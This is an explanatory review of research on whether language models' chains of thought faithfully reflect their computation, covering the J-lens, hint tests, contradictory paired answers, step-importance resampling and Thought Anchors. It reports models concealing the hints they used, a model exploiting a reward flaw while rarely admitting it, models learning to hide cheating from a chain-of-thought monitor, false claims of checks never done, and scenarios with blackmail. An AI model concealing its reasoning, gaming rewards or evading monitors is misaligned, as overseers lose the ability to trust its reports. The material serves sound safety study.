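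The matrix $W_U$ turns a final state into a score for every token, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An activation's effect in one prompt depends on what that prompt requires, so averaging across prompts leaves its general tendency to bring up a word. The logit lens, which omits the matrix $J_\ell$, works less well in earlier layers.

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations at each layer. The J-space consists of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

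For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the intermediate layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, picking replacements at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new intermediate step in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often a swap redirected the answer, not accuracy on two-hop questions. When a swap fails, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the J-lens direction may have missed part of the concept.

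Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the swapped concept already contains the answer, a possibility the Sacramento experiment left open. If the "ant" direction worked only because it included some of "6", it should take effect in the same layers as swapping the answers directly, but it took effect about 17% earlier. In another test, they replaced the concept "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the matching answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength, with countries working best and number words worst.

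The researchers tested how much the J-space contributes by building a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then splitting it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside, which corresponds to words, accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so the part inside the J-space has most of the influence on these answers.

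The lens can also follow more than one unwritten step. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. At the last position in the prompt, the top number in the lens was first 21, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end of the network. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each value affected the result. Opus 4.5 had used two intermediate results within one forward pass, whereas the Llama 2 models often failed to use one. It is a case study in arithmetic and gives no success rate for longer chains. (OpenAI has made its own measurements of what its models can do without a chain of thought.)

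The rhyming experiment gave a similar result with the new method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the model also changed the word before the rhyme.

### What the J-space leaves out

The words in the J-lens capture only part of what the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks.

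When the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same width, it broke its own lines at roughly the right place, although no line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The J-space may therefore omit a quantity that affects the output, as well as include words that play no part in it.

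Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to a division between flexible reasoning, which uses the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. In its summary of the research, Anthropic goes further, saying that blocking the J-space made Claude lose its "higher-order cognitive functions". The experiments on two-hop questions and arithmetic better support the paper's own description, that the model struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

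The J-lens is easier to use than an attribution graph because researchers calculate it once for each model, can then apply it to any prompt, and take the labels from the model's vocabulary. But it identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also doesn't show the links between concepts that an attribution graph does. For example, it shows 21 before 42, but not which parts of the network doubled the 21.

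Researchers outside Anthropic have used the J-lens to look for differences between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the open models Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They compared chains of thought labelled faithful or unfaithful in existing datasets and picked out the J-lens words that best separated the two groups. They then trained a simple classifier on how strongly those words appeared at different layers and stages of the text. Words related to the question's context remained prominent in the faithful chains, and words related to checking increased towards the end, while words for explaining and reporting dominated in the unfaithful chains.

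Across five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains) was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. The best alternative methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on existing labels, so the quality of those labels limits its reliability, and about a quarter of its classifications still differed from the labels.

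## Reasoning models that do not mention the hint they used

When researchers planted an answer in Haiku's trigonometry problem, Haiku changed the steps it wrote, and an attribution graph showed how. A simpler test, which requires only the ability to send prompts, is to ask a model the same question without and then with a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete chain of thought would mention the hint.

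Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the question being tested, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the ordering and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

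Those were ordinary language models. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A longer chain has more room to mention a hint, so later studies tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use.

### Six kinds of hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, using six kinds of hint. Two kinds put social pressure on the model, either by citing an expert's opinion or by claiming that the model had chosen the hinted option before. Three gave the answer away through a visual pattern, the question's metadata, or grading code. The sixth offered the answer as information that someone had obtained without permission.

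The score counts only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, because its reasoning need not mention a hint it ignored. Some switches would happen even without the hint, since a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Switches to options other than the hinted one show roughly how common this is.

Take 100 invented answers to questions with four options, where the model's original answer was never the hinted one. After the researchers add the hint, 50 answers stay the same, 40 change to the hinted option and 10 change to one of the two remaining options. Chance alone therefore moves about five answers to each option, and the hint accounts for about 35 of the 40 switches. If 14 of the chains mention the hint, the mention rate before and after the correction is

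$$\frac{14}{40} = 35\% \qquad \frac{14}{40 - 5} = 40\%$$

The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options and that the reasoning chains behind them do not mention the hint. If the hinted option was already the model's second choice, chance would account for more than five switches.

After correcting for answers that changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that chains omitting the hint tended to be longer than those mentioning it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

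Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the mention rates modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing hinted answers that were wrong. The model learned to use the hints, but Young reports that it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A developer relying on the chains would have missed that the model was exploiting a flaw in its training.

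### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from nine families and answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, producing 41,832 responses. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, not counting the visual hint, which changed few answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

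The number of parameters a model uses per token accounted for only 7% of the variation in these rates, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint and the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement both made a large difference. In a second method, Young counted any chain containing certain phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

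| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase matching and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. Phrase matching accepts any chain that contains "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the chain depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor, write that it will work out the answer independently, and then argue for the professor's option on other grounds. Such a chain reveals the hint but misdescribes its effect.

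The method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by phrase matching, with 98.9%, and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, with 68.3%.

How often DeepSeek R1 mentions the hint depends heavily on the test. The rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. None of these percentages is therefore a general measure of R1's honesty. Comparisons within one study are more informative, and they suggest that reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do. In Chua and Evans's study, for example, DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned the hint only 7% of the time.

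Whether a hint seems meant to help or harm may also affect whether a model mentions it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the chain of thought and in the final response. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the word counts are not enough to show that, because a final response is often a brief statement of the answer. Either way, anyone who sees only the final response will miss most acknowledgements of the hint.

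### Can a chain be faithful without naming the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests count incomplete chains as unfaithful. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to think of arguments for option B and objections to option C. If those arguments then produce the answer, the chain describes part of the real reasoning even though it omits the suggestion.

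Zaman and Srivastava tested three small language models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares placed beside the correct answers in the example questions and beside the suggested answer in the real one. The usual test labelled at least 80% of the chains written after a successful hint as unfaithful. The researchers then ran two other tests on the chains that had failed.

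For the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. For the second, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether it still gave the same answer without a chain. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

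These results show that many of the chains affected the models' answers. However, neither test checks whether the chain gives the model's real reasons. Haiku's invented cosine of 0.8 would pass the first test if removing the text changed the answer. The dispute is partly about how to define faithfulness. Of the four criteria for a faithful explanation, the new tests address causal relevance and dependence, while the hint test addresses completeness. Barez and colleagues require all four, so they consider a chain that omits a decisive hint unfaithful no matter how much its other steps contributed.

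Zaman and Srivastava's most useful experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain the model writes for it, while $x_h$ and $c_h$ are the question with the hint and the chain that results. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

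where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original chain. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint and keep the chain that the model wrote under its influence. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint alone raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If substituting the chain alone raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

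They applied this to chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the hint was influencing the answer through text that did not mention it. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with the model taking the answer from the metadata and then justifying it. The indirect effects are good evidence against the claim that such chains are always written to fit a conclusion already reached. But a reader of these chains would not learn why the model had argued for that option.

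Their evidence that the omissions come from compression is weaker. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% for 16 responses, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. The abstract connects the increase to "tight token limits", but the experiment drew more chains and did not allow longer ones. A rare event also becomes likely over enough attempts. If each chain has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

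$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

even though nine chains in ten omit it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the metadata and black-square hints hardly improved with more samples. Very low starting rates would explain that as well. At 0.1% per chain, 16 attempts give a chance of only 1.6%.

The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Of the mentions it reported, 36% were real, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. The deletion and unlearning findings held when those tests were repeated on chains that contained none of the hint's words. That check doesn't address the judge's errors in the repeated-sampling measure, which directly counts its positive verdicts.

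### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

All these experiments add hints to the prompt, and some of those hints are rare in ordinary use, such as a statement that the user has stolen the answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful chains without adding hints. It tested 15 models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

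For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that the two places are in different hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the places, it argued that "south of" means little for locations on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

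The dataset has 4,834 pairs of questions, and each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues classified a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions: the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes and pick out cases where the model seems to prefer an answer and adapt its argument to fit.

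GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, while DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small thinking budget. The rate was slightly higher with a much larger budget, because the model made up reasons for answering questions it had previously left unanswered for lack of information.

These rates are not comparable with the much higher omission rates in the hint tests because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues' 25% is a share of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including those the model had no difficulty with.

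The contradictions may instead arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls. Its reasoning would then be faithful, but based on inconsistent facts. However, in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs showed a change of argument without a change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. Probes also showed that the model's activations partly encode the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning begins. Ambiguous questions may account for some of the contradictions. Stricter filtering lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, and the researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but it makes rates below 1% hard to interpret.

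### Silent corrections and unexplained leaps

Arcuschin and colleagues also searched for errors that a model makes in one step and corrects later without comment. In one solution, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation $y = 2 \times y$ for the number of bananas in a basket, then used the correct $y = 2 \times 70 = 140$. Between 0% and 2.14% of correct solutions to school and university problems contained such a correction, depending on the model and the dataset.

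The researchers now present this as a negative result. They found no convincing cases except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as evidence for silent correction. If a model remembered the answer, its written steps would still be unfaithful, but the finding would provide little evidence about how it handles new problems.

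The evidence for unexplained leaps is better. The researchers used 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics contest, and examined only solutions with the right final answer. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger $n$, but its text contains no such examination.

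After checking the flagged solutions by hand, the researchers found leaps of this kind in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (19%), compared with 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. The absolute rates depend on the judge. A newer model flagged 24 of the same 69 Claude solutions and 26 of the 114 with extended thinking, but both judges found a lower rate of leaps in the reasoning models.

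A leap is not automatically unfaithful, because the chain may accurately record bad reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore asked each model, in a separate conversation, to evaluate its own steps. Claude and R1 recognised an illogical step in every solution where the researchers had confirmed a leap. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. This is not conclusive, because people also notice mistakes on rereading that they missed while writing. The false claim of a careful examination is clearer evidence, because the chain contains no such examination.

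### When the model needs the text

A model can copy the answer from a hint such as "the answer is C" within a single forward pass, so it does not need to write about the hint in its reasoning. This is the main reason for doubting that low mention rates carry over to more demanding behaviour. If using a hint required a long calculation, the model would have to write out intermediate results, which a reader could see.

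Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that harmful behaviour should leave traces in the chain if it requires planning that the model cannot do without the chain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found in August 2025 that chains are more informative when the model cannot do the task without them. Barez and colleagues accept that the chain may be part of the computation in such tasks. They add that a model's chain may contribute to its answer on one prompt but not on another, so investigators should assess faithfulness task by task.

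The argument applies only to steps that a model cannot do internally. A short decision, such as whether to trust a professor or please a user, may not need written steps even when the rest of the problem does. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models needed their chains by shortening them and checking whether the answers changed.

Hint tests also cover only one factor in the answer. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose and says that it followed a professor's suggestion, but does not mention the patient's weight or kidney function, which also affect the dose. It would pass the hint test, but a doctor still couldn't follow the decision. Meek and colleagues therefore measure monitorability by combining faithfulness with verbosity, which is whether the chain states every factor needed to solve the task. Young reports Meek and colleagues' finding that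 a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. Verbosity can also be measured when a hint has no effect. But a chain can list all the relevant factors even if the model didn't use them, so a high verbosity score doesn't establish that they caused the answer.

### Detecting omissions from activations

A model's activations may still contain a cause that the text leaves out. Wang and colleagues built a classifier from J-lens words that averaged about 0.75 in balanced accuracy, but its performance varied widely across datasets. The BonaFide dataset contains 1,016 chains from ten models that followed a misleading hint, and 87.5% of these chains do not admit it. Calling every chain unfaithful would therefore be right 87.5% of the time but score only 0.5 in balanced accuracy. The J-lens classifier scored 0.852 with activations from Qwen3 and 0.884 with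 those from Llama 3.1. A plain probe on one layer scored 0.819 and 0.789, so much of the signal was available without the J-lens. On difficult biomedical questions, the J-lens classifier scored only 0.641 and 0.621.

Wang and colleagues recorded these activations by feeding finished chains to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so most of them came from a model that had not written the chain. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a chain, for example, the classifier had no access to the computation that produced it. It must therefore be detecting something in the text that another model's activations reflect.

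The language models that judged the text alone did poorly, averaging about 0.58 and 0.50, but they had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. In BonaFide, the correct label depends on whether the chain acknowledges the hint, which a capable reader could often tell from the text. The study supports using activations as an extra signal, but it does not establish that they provide information that a stronger judge would not find in the text.

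### Should anyone treat the chain as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and they are concerned that other researchers already rely on it. They sorted by claim the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented chains to people as explanations but based no method or safety argument on them.

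The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It was 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, though only 3 of 13 on law and finance. A medical system might predict lung cancer from a scan and present its written steps as the reason. If the system had relied on an irrelevant mark in the image, the steps could reassure a doctor who ought to be suspicious.

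GPT-4o classified each paper from excerpts totalling up to 12,000 characters, so it could miss qualifications elsewhere in the paper. The excerpts were the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and sentences around words such as "interpretability". Papers without any of the listed words automatically counted as making no claim, which could lower the total. Barez and colleagues also checked the classifications in the high-stakes fields by hand, but those groups are small. The survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is common, but 21.7% is best read as an estimate.

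Barez and colleagues want researchers to test a chain of thought before using it as an explanation, and to report the result. They still consider chains useful for communication and monitoring. A monitor can catch misconduct if the chain mentions some of it, even if the rest of the account is incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues consider chains more useful for finding flawed answers than for certifying good ones. If a chain mentions that the model used a stolen answer key, that is a reason to reject the answer, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

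Training affects whether models continue to make such admissions. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models' chains of thought revealed that they were cheating on tasks during reinforcement learning. When the researchers based part of the reward on a monitor's verdict about the chain, the models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to cheat.

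## Which steps of a written solution change the answer

Deleting a whole chain of thought, as Zaman and Srivastava did, tests whether the text affects the answer but not which part of it does. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps in a reasoning model's solution to a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This step left its chance of reaching its final answer unchanged. At step 305, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovered a wrong sign in the point's placement and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

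### Importance as advantage

To measure a step, Du and colleagues cut the solution just before it and let the model finish from there 50 times. They do the same from just after the step and compare how often the continuations end in a chosen answer. The difference is what researchers in reinforcement learning call the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the question with all the steps so far, and $a$ is the next step. Before the model writes the step, its chance of reaching the chosen answer is $V(s)$. Afterwards, the chance is $Q(s,a)$. For step 305 the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A negative advantage means the step made the answer less likely.

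The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave, and these differ when the solution is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 25 and the model eventually answers 17. If a slip lowers the chance of 25 from 60% to 10% and raises the chance of 17 from 30% to 85%, it has an advantage of −0.50 towards the correct answer and +0.55 towards the model's own. Du and colleagues call the advantage towards the model's own answer self-advantage, and use it for most of their analysis because they want to explain what the model did, whether or not it was right.

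### Separating real changes from chance

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50% both before and after a step, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

so a gap of ten percentage points often appears when nothing has changed. In the worst case, a comparison of two neighbouring points can reliably detect only jumps of about 28 points. Long solutions make this worse. In a 300-step solution with no real changes, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 15 steps.

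Du and colleagues therefore analyse the whole series of estimates. An algorithm divides the series into stretches where the chance stays roughly level, with a penalty for each extra division so that it adds one only where the data strongly support it. A stretch of 25 steps pools 1,250 samples, enough to detect a jump of ten points. The researchers call a step consequential if they can place a jump at that exact step and there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds ten points. Only 7,563 of the 17,310 detected jumps met both conditions.

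To check the labels, they repeated the selection with half of the samples and tested the selected steps on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of those steps passed again, compared with 10–36% of the steps flagged by comparing one pair of neighbours at a time.

The method handles gradual change badly. When the researchers simulated a climb spread evenly over five steps, the method attributed it to a single step in 81% of cases. They estimate that such climbs occur in 4–13% of real solutions, most often in thinking mode, where a model writes a long reasoning chain before its answer.

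### Few steps make a difference

The main experiments used the open model Qwen3 in versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With thinking mode off, each version wrote ten solutions to each of 180 problems from six sources, ranging from school word problems to AIME, a difficult American math competition. The smallest version also attempted problems from three of these sources with thinking mode on.

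About 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. These figures are probably too low, because in simulations the procedure misses about half of all 15-point jumps, and it discards jumps it cannot locate exactly. Even so, most individual steps almost certainly do little to change the likely final answer.

In the smallest model's correct solutions without thinking mode, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were most often consequential. In its incorrect solutions, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model sometimes ended with a wrong answer that its earlier steps had not led to. Solutions to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier problems often had none. Giving the model a hint had a similar effect to making the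 question easier. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of responses contained a consequential step when the model had no hint, compared with 15% when it had one.

### Steps that are necessary but have no advantage

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of reaching the correct answer at each step of a solution. For the smallest model, this chance was reliably above 50% at every step in 24% of solutions with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. This share also rose with model size, from 25% to 39%. They conclude that thinking mode and scale help mainly by giving the model "strong priors on the answer before the first reasoning step".

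That conclusion goes too far. The chance of a correct answer at the first step includes the benefit of all the reasoning the model has yet to write. A model that reliably works out the answer will therefore have a high chance from the start, even if it could not answer without the working. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) give an example in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked Ministral 3 8B to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with 31 operations. It got 99.2% right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately, where guessing would give 50%. Because success was almost certain from the start, no step had much room to raise the chance, yet the model clearly needed the steps.

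Du and colleagues recognise this distinction elsewhere in their paper, where they also use true-or-false expressions to explain that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. The 61% may also be inflated because they left out thinking-mode solutions longer than 600 steps. These were about a fifth of the total and probably came mostly from hard problems.

Advantage can be small for another reason. $V(s)$ averages over everything the model might write next, including the step being measured, so a step the model was almost certain to write cannot differ much from the average. Du and colleagues derive the exact relation to a comparison that leaves the step out:

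$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes the step and $A_{\text{LOO}}$ compares it only with the alternatives. Say a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then succeeds in 95% of cases, but succeeds in only 45% after writing something else. Its chance beforehand is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the step has an advantage of only 0.05. Compared with the alternatives, it is worth 0.50.

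### Finding the important steps by reading

Many researchers ask a language model to read a chain of thought and pick out the steps that matter. Du and colleagues tested this with four Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, its correct answer, a full solution and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage. They scored the resulting rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the consequential steps come first. On solutions from the benchmarks used for training, the best model scored 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking. A perfect model could reach only about 0.6, because the labels are themselves estimates.

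Training the models on measured examples helped, but mainly with incorrect solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in incorrect solutions, close to the best achievable. In correct solutions, 8–16% were consequential, and the best achievable was 72%. Part of the success on incorrect solutions may come from simply picking the step that states the final answer, because that step is so often consequential there.

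The largest trained critic was hardly better than the smallest. Stronger judges might still do better, but this result suggests that a step's wording contains limited information about its effect. That is plausible because the effect depends on what else this particular model might have written, which the text doesn't record.

### Shortening and corrupting the chain

Resampling takes a lot of compute, because 50 continuations at every step of a 300-step solution add up to about 15,000. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, used interventions that need less compute on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions with reasoning chains that averaged four sentences.

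"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cut off each reasoning chain after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. If the answer stays the same without any chain, the model did not need the text to reach it. The text may still describe the model's reasons accurately, because the model might have gone through the same argument internally.

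The researchers also inserted mistakes into the chains. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% partway through the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the altered sentence. When the answer stays the same, it is unclear whether the model ignored the chain or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

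Two further tests checked for computation not visible in the text. When a language model reworded the chains without seeing the questions, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not depend on information encoded in the exact wording. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so extra processing time alone did not explain the benefit. Both results apply to a 2023 model with short chains. Models trained with reinforcement learning on long chains could behave differently.

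On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This is more direct evidence that capable models need the text less for easy questions, although Lanham and colleagues interpret it as less faithful reasoning in more capable models. They acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the chain.

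### Resampling from each sentence

Cutting a reasoning chain short and forcing an answer shows what the model would answer at that point, which can be a poor guide to what it would answer if it continued. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) illustrates this with the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13 the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses its importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

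The researchers studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct, written by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time. When the researchers forced the model to answer partway through a solution, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let it continue 100 times from each sentence, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more. Once the model has decided to do a calculation, the calculation often follows almost automatically.

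Their comparison leaves out continuations whose first new sentence means much the same as the original. Such a sentence provides no information about what happens without the idea. They then measure the change in the distribution of answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel R) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{R(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of continuations ending in answer $x$ without the sentence and $R(x)$ is the share with it. Du and colleagues object that this number has no direction. With two possible answers that start out equally likely, a sentence that raises the right one to 90% and a sentence that lowers it to 10% both score 0.51. The filter also leaves few continuations to compare when the model nearly always writes the same thing. But it comes closer than plain advantage to asking what would happen without the idea, which Du and colleagues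 did not test because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different.

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually plans, doubts and checks. This evidence is only correlational, and a sentence's position in the text affects its attention score. To test for causation, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later tokens changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to two later sentences, one stating the conflict with 19 and one explaining it by the leading zero.

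Blocking attention measures one sentence's direct effect on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them. The two measures correlated at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider these values substantial given the noise, but they are too low for one method to replace the other. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

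### Text the model would not have written

Inserted text has a similar problem, since the model may ignore a handwritten sentence because it doesn't fit the model's line of thought. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such insertions with sentences the model produced at the same point. The study used test scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail or reveal private information. The inserted sentences, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns.

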